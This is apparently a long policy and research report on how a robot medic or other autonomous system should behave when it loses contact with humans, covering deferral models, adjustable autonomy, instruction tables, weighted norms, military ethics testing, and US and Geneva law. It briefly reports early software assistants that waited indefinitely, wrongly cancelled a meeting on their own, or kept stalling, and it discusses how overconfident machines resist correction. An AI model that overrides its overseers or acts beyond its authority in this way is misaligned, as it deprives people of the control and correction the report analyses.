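In the main example, a human wants an assistant program to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

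If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The improvement comes from running old code on the old system, which the human used to refuse because the code might have caused a crash.

The example suggests that the robot medic should take low-risk steps without calling and save its calls for treatments such as traction. The doctor could then infer from a call, even before hearing about the leg, that the robot was considering a riskier treatment. But the doctor has to take that into account. Garber and colleagues show that when the human ignores what the request itself implies, giving the human more information can sometimes make the result worse.

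One side can safely decide alone if it knows, or can be sent, everything the other has observed. A weak radio link can carry only some of that information. Being able to send more messages over it never lowers the best expected result, but it can make the machine defer less. In one constructed case, allowing one more possible message takes the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting. So a robot with a better link might ask less often, and that alone wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

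*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a different response to private information. It separates a machine's goals into five parts and ranks them strictly, with deference to humans first and the task last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. The robot medic's behavior would depend heavily on how its designers defined deference when nobody answers. If they defined it as waiting for approval, saving the Marine's life could never justify acting without that approval.

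### Ask, wait, buy time, act

In a one-round game, the robot can't hand a decision to a human, wait, and then take it back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) studies plans that allow this, called transfer-of-control strategies. H(5)A, for example, means giving the human five minutes to decide, then letting the agent decide. A strategy can also include D, an action that gains time but has some drawback, so HDA means asking the human, gaining time, and then letting the agent decide.

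The idea came out of failures with office software. In 2000, Scerri and colleagues ran Electric Elves at the University of Southern California, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. In an early version, an assistant that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. One assistant then reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

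To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the price and benefit of buying time. For each moment at which an answer might arrive, they take the quality of the decision minus the waiting cost so far, weight it by the chance of an answer at that moment, and add up the results. They draw three conclusions:

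- The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. If the chance of an answer stays constant and waiting costs don't accelerate, that point never comes, and an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting.
- Buying time is most useful when the chance of an answer is middling. If it is very low, the extra time is wasted, and if it is very high, the answer would have come anyway.
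- No single strategy is best everywhere, and no fixed number of time-buying steps is either.

In the office, users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so the best strategy changed when they left the room. The final version of the assistant chose a strategy to fit the situation, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving meetings to lunchtime. It handled nearly 700 meetings over seven months. Because its decisions only affected meetings, people could usually repair the damage when it stopped waiting for an answer too early.

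Newer work applies the idea to robots and AI agents. *TEAR* (2026) describes a program that passes control of a robot arm between a remote operator and the robot's own software, depending on the state of the network and the task. The program runs on the robot because a remote one would be unreachable when it was most needed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, suggests that AI agents could use such strategies too, but that the models would have to account for whether a human is available and whether an action is reversible, both of which matter at the roadside.

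### How long should the robot wait?

A small model makes the trade-off concrete. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

The robot chooses the right treatment with probability p, and the doctor with probability q. A right choice is worth 1 if made immediately, but its value decays at rate L per minute, to e^(−Lt) after t minutes. A wrong choice is worth nothing. Contact returns at random at rate h per minute, so the average outage lasts 1/h minutes. The doctor answers as soon as contact returns.

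Consider waiting one more short moment. There is a chance, proportional to h, that the doctor takes over and raises the probability of a right choice from p to q. Meanwhile, the robot's own option loses value at rate Lp. Waiting is better only while

h(q − p) > Lp, or h > Lp/(q − p).

Suppose the robot is right 80% of the time and the doctor 95%, and the benefit decays at 0.05 per minute. Then h must exceed 0.05 × 0.8/0.15, or about 0.27 per minute, so the robot should wait only if outages average less than 3.75 minutes. The table shows how this limit changes, with the doctor's accuracy held at 95%.

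| Robot's accuracy (p) | Decay per minute (L) | Waiting pays if the average outage is under |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 11.7 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.75 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 18.75 minutes |

The last row shows the value of a holding action. If a low-risk step cuts the decay from 0.05 to 0.01 per minute, waiting remains the better choice for outages up to five times as long. With a ten-minute average outage, acting at once is worth 0.80 and waiting without the holding action is worth 0.63, so the robot should act. The holding action raises the value of waiting to 0.86, so the robot should then wait for the doctor, even though neither of them has become better at deciding.

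This works only for steps that slow the harm, as pressing on an open wound may. Marking the Marine's position doesn't slow the harm, but it may free the robot to drive uphill for a signal, which raises h. For bleeding inside the thigh, there may be no low-risk step that slows it much, and the robot then has to rely on the first three rows.

### When a time limit makes sense

If h is constant, ten minutes of silence don't change the chance of a reply in the next ten. Waiting and acting compare the same way at every moment, so a robot that was right to start waiting should never give up. A rule such as "wait five minutes, then act" therefore makes no sense. Scerri and colleagues' first conclusion has the same implication.

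Outages vary in length, though. A passing truck may block the signal for a minute, while a broken antenna may end contact for the day. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the outage is a long one, because short outages tend to end first. The same effect appears in mixed batches of components, where the overall failure rate falls with time even if each type fails at a constant rate. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains that the weak components fail first, so strong ones make up a growing share of the survivors.

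Suppose that 80% of outages are short, with contact returning at a rate of 0.5 per minute, and 20% are long, with contact returning at 0.01 per minute. At the start, the combined rate is about 0.40, above the 0.27 needed to justify waiting. After about 2.6 minutes of silence, the chance that the outage is a long one has risen from 20% to 48% and the combined rate has fallen to 0.27, so the robot should stop waiting and act.

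In this example, acting at once is worth 0.80, waiting indefinitely is worth 0.72, and waiting up to 2.6 minutes is worth 0.82. Asking with a good time limit is therefore only slightly better than acting at once, while waiting without a limit is worse by a larger margin.

The average outage in this mixture is 21.6 minutes. An engineer who used that figure in the formula for constant h would tell the robot not to wait at all, even though four outages in five average only two minutes. To set a time limit, designers need to know how outage lengths are distributed. A holding action helps here too, because cutting the decay to 0.01 raises the limit from 2.6 minutes to about 7.6.

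### What the model leaves out

The model gives a wrong treatment a value of zero, but a wrong treatment may do harm. Suppose a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, and that the harm and the benefit shrink at the same rate over time. Acting alone is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the doctor's choice 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the robot should wait for the doctor when outages average up to 10 minutes, instead of up to 3.75. If a wrong choice does five times as much harm as a right one does good, which seems possible for morphine, acting alone is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the robot should never act alone, however long the outage lasts.

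The calculation also leaves out the patients at the field hospital. Suppose each minute of waiting harms them by 0.02, on the scale where a right choice for the Marine is worth 1. The longest average outage worth waiting out then falls from 3.75 minutes to 2.5. A time limit can now make sense even if h is constant, because waiting helps the Marine less and less while the harm per minute to the other patients stays the same. If outages average two minutes, the robot should stop waiting after about 11 minutes.

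The model also treats p as known. Field trials have measured how accurately machines assess casualties, but a robot's average score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on this leg. If the robot puts p at 0.9 and the true figure for such injuries is 0.6, it will act without waiting whenever outages average more than about a minute, although it should wait even when they average almost 12 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. When out of contact, an overconfident robot will also stop trying to reach the doctor sooner than a less confident one.

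## Instructions given before the mission and changes made during it

Before the robot leaves, humans can give it the figures that the waiting model needs, together with instructions for the casualties it may meet.

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, where a human steers or supervises as events unfold. They give four reasons for using it. The signal may not get through, because the robot is underground or the enemy is jamming it. The unit may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Events may move too fast for a human to step in, or there may be more robots than the operators can handle. Under radio silence, the robot could call a doctor but has orders not to. Someone therefore has to decide before departure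 whether a dying Marine justifies a transmission that could give away the unit's position.

Real-time control depends on an accurate picture of what is happening now, whereas prior control depends on what van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine what will matter morally in future situations. In their example, someone at a base sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids sacred buildings. That person can't intervene, but still controls what the drone does if the village is as they pictured it. They may have lost control if the drone meets a funeral procession, because they never gave it an instruction about funerals.

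Shorter missions make forecasting easier. The Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars, circles for up to two hours looking for the type of radar its operator chose, then strikes without further human input. The operator therefore only has to predict conditions two hours ahead. A robot medic's instructions could also have a time limit, but the robot might still be on the road when they expired, so someone must also decide what replaces them.

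### Planning for a casualty

Planning has roughly five steps:

1. List the situations that the robot may meet, using records of past missions and the knowledge of people who have travelled the route.
2. Rank the things that matter, such as a life against a delivery time, and forbid some acts outright.
3. Choose the fallback behaviour for contact loss.
4. Run the instructions in simulation and look for results that nobody would defend.
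5. Revise the instructions and test them again, including after real missions.

The officer also has to choose how much detail to give. The officer can prescribe actions, such as a route and a list of permitted stops, or set a goal, such as getting the medicine through without letting anyone on the road die, and leave the robot to work out the actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that setting a goal requires the human to understand how the machine will pursue it. A driver using satellite navigation doesn't need to know the algorithm, only that the device follows the roads and the basic traffic rules. An officer would find it much harder to predict how a robot will weigh a fracture against a late delivery.

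A playbook is a compromise between the two, a set of plans agreed beforehand that a human can call up by name. *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a thesis, compared instructions by task, by playbook and by goal in a simulated kitchen where people cooked with an AI partner whose abilities were impaired to different degrees. Each form had strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment gives no reason to use one of them for every mission. The experiment also did not test decisions that put lives at risk.

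### An instruction table for the robot medic

The table below is an invented example. It uses four questions: whether the casualty's life is in danger, whether the cargo is urgent, whether the robot can see anyone else who could help, and whether it can reach a human with authority.

| Casualty's life in danger? | Cargo urgent? | Other help in sight? | In contact | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
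| Yes | No | No | Stop, call the doctor, treat as instructed | Stop, press on any open wound, keep calling |
| Yes | No | Yes | Alert the helper, call the doctor, stay | Alert the helper, stay, keep calling |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop and ask the officer which comes first | Press on any open wound and call for five minutes, then mark the position and deliver |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert the helper, report, deliver | Alert the helper, deliver, report on arrival |
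| No | No | No | Stop and ask whether to stay | Mark the position, deliver, report on arrival |
| No | Yes | No | Report the position, deliver | Mark the position, deliver, report on arrival |
| No | Either | Yes | Report, deliver | Deliver, report on arrival |

In every row, the robot may not apply traction or give morphine without a doctor's approval. The five minutes in the third row is a placeholder for whatever limit the waiting model produces.

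The table covers the original scenario but produces a poor result. The Marine is bleeding inside the thigh, the medicine is urgent, and nobody else is in sight. If the robot is out of contact, it finds no open wound to press on, calls for five minutes and drives away. A commander might accept that result for the sake of the patients at the hospital, or might be appalled and lift the ban on traction for this case. Either way, the commander can see the result before the robot leaves, which is the main advantage of writing instructions down.

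Four yes-or-no questions produce 16 cases. If the casualty's condition and the cargo's urgency each have three levels instead of two, there are 36. The total rises to 324 if there may be one, two or several casualties, and if a casualty may agree to treatment, refuse it or be unable to answer. Three more yes-or-no questions, about daylight, enemy fire and whether the robot can leave the road, raise it to 2,592. Ten questions with three answers each would produce 59,049 cases. An officer who spent one minute on each case would need about 123 eight-hour days.

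Nobody would review every case, because many can share an instruction. The last row of the table, for example, gives the same instruction for urgent and non-urgent cargo. But anyone who combines cases assumes that the difference between them doesn't matter, and the count leaves out questions that nobody thought to ask.

Suppose the medicine is a drug that slows bleeding, and the robot is carrying ten doses. The table has an entry for cargo that may arrive late but none for cargo that could save the casualty, so after five minutes the robot drives away with the drug the bleeding man needs.

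Adding a final row that reads "in any other case, stop and call" would not help. The robot has an answer to all four questions, so it always finds a matching row before the final one, even when its case is unusual. Once someone notices the gap, they can close it by adding a fifth question, which doubles the number of cases from 16 to 32.

Software can help find such gaps. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a process in which a language model invents a situation that challenges a rule for robots and poses a question with two possible answers. The process then uses the question to write an amendment that makes the rule more general. Given the robot medic's table, the process might well come up with the case of the useful cargo. But it can't show that no gaps remain, and each amendment could create a new conflict between rules.

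### What the naval project built for conflicting norms

The project that produced the robot medic scenario later worked on such conflicts. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents a method that lets a robot temporarily suspend a norm. Each norm has a weight, which is the penalty for suspending it for one time step, and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

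One approach expresses the norms in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements containing words such as "always" and "until". It models the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each result of each action. This lets the robot weigh outcomes that are possible but not certain, which many logical approaches to norms can't do.

The method was tested on a simulated cleaning robot with up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let humans get injured (40,000).

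In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, about 2.97, against 200 for damaging itself, so it waits. In another, it finds broken glass and can't warn the human nearby, who has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up, even though this damages it.

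In the last test, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting is about 4, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 100. The total of about 104 is less than 200, so the robot warns the human, even though this may interrupt a call, and leaves the glass.

That choice depends heavily on the 1% reduction per step. With a reduction of 0.1%, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up, even though nobody had changed any norm's weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether later violations should count for less. In the robot medic's case, the same setting would partly determine how much a hospital patient's suffering in an hour counts relative to the Marine's suffering now.

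The method suits a robot that may lose contact, because it does most of its planning before the robot acts and needs no radio afterwards. A commander could also read the weights and argue about them. However, humans must supply both the norms and the weights, and the robot must know the probability of every result in advance. Using weights in place of a table also doesn't remove the problem of scale, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of norms. The robot can keep or suspend each norm at each step, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for 20.

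The Tufts HRI Lab's project page lists further work on how robots can learn norms, reject inappropriate orders and take account of consent. At the start of the project, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute said that Bringsjord's group would demonstrate two robots, one that gives in to a desire for revenge and one whose moral logic restrains it. But a robot needs norms that match human ones before it can resolve conflicts between norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz acknowledged in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. The designers picked the 40,000 in the cleaning example, and they would also have to pick a weight for the Marine's life.

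### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Humans who write a robot's instructions need to know how it will behave under them. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is for an autonomous system, and how ready a system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations that December, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme concentrates on autonomous weapons but doesn't build them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme, so it should end around the end of 2026 if it began with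 those contracts.

Adherence to the commander's intent is central to the programme, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page. The technology chief of CoVar, one of the contractors, said in a statement from the simulation company Duality that CoVar represents both the intent and the scenarios as knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). As with tracking, a robot could pass such a test by faithfully carrying out a bad decision.

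Kitware received $3.9 million and planned to test systems against hundreds of synthetic scenarios (Kitware, 2024). The most detailed result so far appears to come from its team, in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). *REBAR* acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the programme, but most of the organisations involved also belong to Kitware's ASIMOV team.

REBAR starts from five principles the Defense Department has adopted for AI, including reliability and traceability, and breaks them into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Engineers rate the conditions that make each of these harder, such as rain, fog and altitude, on a shared scale up to 100. A success receives the rating of the easiest condition, so a drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog but no rain gets a low score. A failure receives no score and lowers a separate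 confidence figure, the share of tests passed.

The score and the confidence have to be read together, because failing a test can raise the score. The score is the lowest difficulty among the tests passed. In a worked example, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, for a score of 30 and a confidence of 100%. On the next run it fails the easiest test, so its confidence drops to about 67% but its score rises to 50.

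Diller and colleagues then tried REBAR on a simulated drone that searches for military targets such as mobile radars, using 215 set-ups at 12 levels of difficulty. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But even in easy set-ups, it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have held back, which a test of mission success alone would not have shown. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

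The set-ups varied the drone's direction of approach, the targets' concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians, but not the radio link. REBAR's idea of difficulty also fits the robot medic poorly. Choosing between the Marine and the hospital is hard even in perfect weather, but if rain is among the rated conditions, a dry day gives the choice the lowest possible rating. Users can change the list of conditions, so this is a problem with the examples more than with the whole approach.

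Combining several values into one score creates another difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) want humans to design the ethical measures before a simulation, the computer to weight them, and humans to choose among the resulting options afterwards. In their example, a simulated weapon faces two scenarios, one where protecting friendly forces matters more and one where the ethical questions are more complex. The computer ranks the scenarios by how favourable each is for using the weapon. Akay, Tolley and Abbass are at the University of New South Wales, though their paper lists only the US Defense Department as a funder.

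The first scenario scores higher under two of Akay and colleagues' three weighting methods, by 9.94 to 8.92 and by 9.5 to 9.0. The second scores higher under the third method, which includes an expert's expectations, by 9.86 to 4.77. That method gives 93% of the weight to proportionality, a measure of whether the use of force is ethically acceptable, because the simulation differed most from the expert's expectations on that measure. This doesn't mean the expert thought it important. Akay and colleagues also accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should get less weight because they do little to distinguish the options. That is reasonable for ranking the options, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to send the machine at all. Akay and colleagues rely on humans having already built the importance of casualties into the measures.

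Commanders can also rehearse. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software at West Point in which users divide tasks between human teams and autonomous weapons and get an ethical score for their decisions. In similar exercises, officers who send out robot medics could practice imagining what the robots might encounter.

### Watching the mission and changing it

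While the link works, a human operator can handle cases that the table doesn't cover. The operator needs to see where the robot is, what it is doing, which instruction it is following and how old that information is. A map icon showing that the robot has stopped isn't enough if the operator can't tell that it stopped beside a person. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore include ethical and legal factors in what an operator needs to be aware of.

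One person may not have all the relevant information. The crew of a Reaper, a large military drone, often includes a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst, who have to share what they know. In the robot medic's case, a doctor understands the injury, the officer knows the mission, and hospital staff know how much medicine they have left. All three might send sensible orders that contradict each other, so the robot needs a rule for whose order prevails.

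Suppose a helicopter brings the hospital its medicine and the officer wants the robot to stay with the Marine. The officer sends a new order that identifies the one it replaces. The robot checks that the sender has authority, that the order is newer than the one it is following, and that it can still carry the new order out. It then confirms that it has accepted the order. If it is doing something it can't safely abandon, such as applying traction, it first has to finish the task or secure the leg.

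If the confirmation is lost, the officer can't tell whether the robot is staying or leaving. A message acknowledging the confirmation could be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. When any message may be lost, no number of messages can make both sides certain that they agree. The officer should plan for the possibility that the order never arrived, perhaps by sending a human medic too.

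An order can also become outdated. At two o'clock the officer hears that an evacuation team is ten minutes from the Marine and orders the robot to leave him and deliver the medicine. The link then fails. Five minutes later an ambush turns the team back, but the robot has already left, following its most recent order. "Leave when the team arrives" would have been a better order because the robot could have checked the condition itself. An expiry time also helps when the robot can't observe the relevant condition.

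Some changes don't need a long-range link. In a scenario from Johns Hopkins APL's *Medics and Machines*, a medic treating several casualties asks a four-legged robot to fetch a breathing kit, then has it take over squeezing the ventilation bag. A second robot measures another casualty's vital signs and sends them back. David Handelman, who leads the work, wants people to be able to modify a robot's behaviour in the field because plans don't always work once fighting starts. His team has also found that shared playbooks help humans and robots predict what their teammates will do.

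A robot medic that has lost its operator could take orders in the same way from a medic it meets, or from the Marine. Its advance instructions then have to specify whose orders it should follow and on which matters. The Marine should be able to refuse traction, but perhaps not to claim all ten doses of the drug. An enemy in a stolen uniform could redirect the robot if it took orders from anyone in uniform.

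van Diggelen and colleagues describe a more ambitious arrangement in which humans and machines work as a team, coordinate when they need to and otherwise operate without communicating. They consider it not yet feasible, because machines have only elementary skills for teamwork and humans would need good grounds for trusting them. They also warn that responsibility becomes harder to assign when more people share control or exercise it less directly.

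### Five fallback behaviours

Suppose that the link fails just as the robot reaches the Marine. What happens to him depends on the fallback behaviour.

- **Stop.** The robot stays with him and may help searchers to find him, but he gets no treatment and the hospital gets no medicine. If the link had failed a kilometre earlier, the robot would never have found him.
- **Retrace the route.** The robot drives back to where it last had a signal. If that is 600 metres away and it travels at two metres per second, it can call a doctor after five minutes and be back after ten, plus the length of the call. That is fine for a stable fracture and may be far too slow for a bleeding thigh. If the robot's antenna is broken, the trip is useless.
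- **Return to base.** Someone at the base eventually learns about the Marine, but he waits for the whole journey and for a rescue team to come out. The delivery fails as well.
- **Carry on.** The medicine arrives and the robot can report the Marine's position at the hospital. He does better than under a return to base if the hospital is closer.
- **Act on delegated authority.** The robot gives treatments that humans approved beforehand for this situation. The Marine may get traction in time, but if the robot has misread the leg, it may injure him.

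Designers can combine these fallbacks. For example, the robot might search for a signal within 200 metres, come back, and then act on delegated authority if it still can't reach anyone. Designers can also make the fallback depend on whether the robot has found a casualty, so that it doesn't respond to a lost link on an empty road the same way it would beside a dying Marine.

### Standing orders and calls to a doctor

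Emergency medical services have long delegated authority in this way. A standing order is a doctor's written authorisation for medics to give a treatment without calling first. In many services, paramedics may give aspirin for a suspected heart attack under a standing order, but must call a doctor before less routine steps, such as exceeding the usual dose of a painkiller. Some services also have a protocol for communication failure, which lists the treatments paramedics may give without the usual call when they cannot reach anyone. It typically requires a report afterwards.

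Together, these documents establish whether each treatment is allowed when no doctor can be reached. A robot medic could have the same three lists: treatments it may give at once, treatments it may give only after trying and failing to reach a doctor, and treatments it may never give alone. Traction might go on the second list and morphine on the third.

Whether paramedics should have to call a doctor before giving a treatment depends on how often the doctor improves the decision and how long the call takes. Suppose that in 100 three-minute calls, the doctor improves the treatment of four patients and worsens that of one. If each change matters as much to the patient as 40 minutes of delay, the calls gain a net 3 × 40 = 120 minutes but lose 300 to delay. If paramedics call only about the 20 hardest cases, and those include all five changes, the gain is still 120 minutes but the loss falls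 to 60. This is the argument for handling routine cases under standing orders and calling only about the difficult ones.

Real services would have to measure these quantities, which is difficult. A doctor who changes the treatment hasn't necessarily improved it. If paramedics call a doctor about the sickest patients, comparing those patients with the rest is also misleading, because they would do worse anyway. It would be fairer to assign similar cases to one rule or the other at random and compare what happened to the patients.

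Standing orders only partly carry over to robots, because they leave much unwritten. An order to give aspirin for a suspected heart attack is written for someone who can recognise a heart attack, will notice if the patient mentions an allergy, and will stop if the patient refuses. Paramedics learn these things in training and can lose their licence if they ignore them. A robot medic would need instructions or tested skills for each, and a human would have to answer for its mistakes.

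### The defibrillator as a precedent

An automated external defibrillator makes one narrow life-and-death decision without a doctor. It measures the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest and determines whether a shock could restore a useful rhythm. If so, a semi-automatic model prompts the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one gives a warning and delivers the shock itself. Neither needs a radio link, because the people who designed and tested the device set the rule for when to shock in advance.

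The American Heart Association published performance goals for these devices in 1997. They are stricter for some rhythms than for others:

| Heart rhythm | Correct decision | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | Shock | Over 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | Shock | Over 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
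| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | Over 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock would not help | No shock | Over 95% |

The goals allow a defibrillator to miss almost one in ten cases of coarse fibrillation, but to shock fewer than one in 100 normal rhythms. People judged which mistake was worse and wrote that judgement into a standard before any emergency. The device can also recheck the rhythm a couple of minutes later, so it can sometimes deliver a shock it missed the first time.

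A robot medic could have a similar standard for each treatment, but the defibrillator's task is easier. It measures one signal and chooses between two actions, and its makers can test it on recordings that specialists have already labelled. Before the device analyses anything, a human rescuer has found someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally, and has decided to attach the pads. Most people connected to it are therefore close to death and have little to lose from a shock.

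The robot medic has to find its own patient, who may be awake and in no immediate danger. Engineers might still turn part of its job into a problem like the defibrillator's by having doctors examine a large set of leg injuries and agree on which ones needed traction, then testing the robot against their answers. Doctors could not label the choice between the Marine and the hospital this way, because they might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the robot should stop.

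## What law and official rules require when contact is lost

The officer who writes a robot medic's instructions has to work within other people's rules. Treaties bind the states that join them, and an EU regulation binds companies and users directly. A Defense Department directive binds the department's staff until the department rewrites it, and a voluntary code is not binding.

### Directive 3000.09 and weapons that lose contact

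The best-known American rules on military autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), had one sentence specifically about loss of contact. It covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon could not select and attack new targets by itself, but it could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already chosen.

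The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose new targets during an outage would therefore count as autonomous. With some exceptions, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before the military could use it.

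Both versions also cover weapons that cannot complete an attack within the time the commander and operator intended. Under the 2012 text, such a weapon must break off or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 text replaces "seek" with "obtain". The drafters may have meant the same thing, but the new wording makes it clearer that a weapon must break off if its request for input gets no reply. The 2023 text also adds limits on the area of an attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and geography.

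Another change makes supervision depend more on the communications link. Some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and vehicles don't need the senior officials' approval. The 2012 exemption required the weapon to be in the same place as people. Scharre points out that those people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons located away from the base they defend and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. If nobody is near the weapon, the supervisor can stop it only through a working connection. The department's revised glossary still lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of a weapon's failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

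Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could include judgement exercised before the mission. Neither version requires a human in the loop for every attack.

Both versions of the directive exclude unarmed, unmanned platforms, so neither determines what an unarmed robot medic should do. If the robot carried a gun to defend itself, the directive would govern its use of the gun during an outage, but not whether it should stop for the Marine or apply traction. The rule for weapons would also be a poor one to copy for medical care, because a robot that stopped halfway through applying traction could leave the leg worse than before.

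### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a rapid update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

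The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting. The article also reports that the United States and Russia pressed for about 15 hours to weaken a draft on the final day of UN talks in Geneva that month on a possible autonomous weapons treaty. Negotiators removed provisions including a requirement for a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack.

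Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers all AI that national security agencies adopt, armed or not, so it would apply to a military robot medic. It requires systems to be both "steerable", meaning that humans can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and "controllable", meaning that humans can monitor them and correct them when necessary. Humans can steer a robot before it departs, but a remote operator cannot control it without a link. The White House did not specify what a system should do when humans have steered it but can no longer control it. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so the Marine could not sue under it.

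### What the Geneva Conventions require for the wounded

The law of war begins with the casualty, whatever kind of machine or person finds him. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, binds the United States and every other member of the UN. Four of its rules bear on the robot medic:

- **Search and collection.** Under Article 15, the parties to a conflict must take "all possible measures", without delay, to search for and collect the wounded and ensure their adequate care.
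- **Care without discrimination.** Under Article 12, a party must care for the wounded in its power, including enemy wounded, and may not disadvantage anyone because of nationality or similar grounds. It may not wilfully leave them without medical help.
- **Order of treatment.** Article 12 also provides that "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one casualty before another.
- **Unforeseen cases.** Under Article 45, each party must work out the detailed execution of these duties through its commanders-in-chief, and "provide for unforeseen cases" in line with the Convention's general principles.

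Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends similar protection to wounded civilians in international conflicts. It requires care to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind the United States as a treaty.

### Who owes the duty when only a robot is there?

The Convention places the duties on parties to the conflict. A robot is not a party, so it cannot breach the Convention, but the state that sent it still owes the duties, and the measures available to that state include anything the robot could have done. If the robot can recognise a casualty and record his position, the state can easily help searchers find him. An army that never programmed such a robot to report casualties would struggle to claim that it had taken all possible measures.

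The duty to collect the wounded is a duty to try, since no army can find and save everyone. A commander may reasonably delay collecting them if the rescuers would come under fire. That reason for delay is weaker when a robot can go instead, because no rescuer has to risk their life, though a stationary robot might reveal a nearby unit's position. An army with robot medics may therefore have to do more to meet its legal duty.

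A mission-first instruction is not automatically unlawful. Its legality depends on what the mission is for, and on what the robot does for the people it passes. These are likely results under the First Convention:

| Advance instruction | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Deliver first if the hospital's patients need help more urgently | Lawful if the facts support it, because medical urgency decides the order |
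| Deliver any cargo first, but mark and report casualties | Uncertain: it depends on the cargo, the danger and what else the robot could do |
| Deliver first, and neither stop for casualties nor report them | Probably a breach, because reporting them is usually possible |
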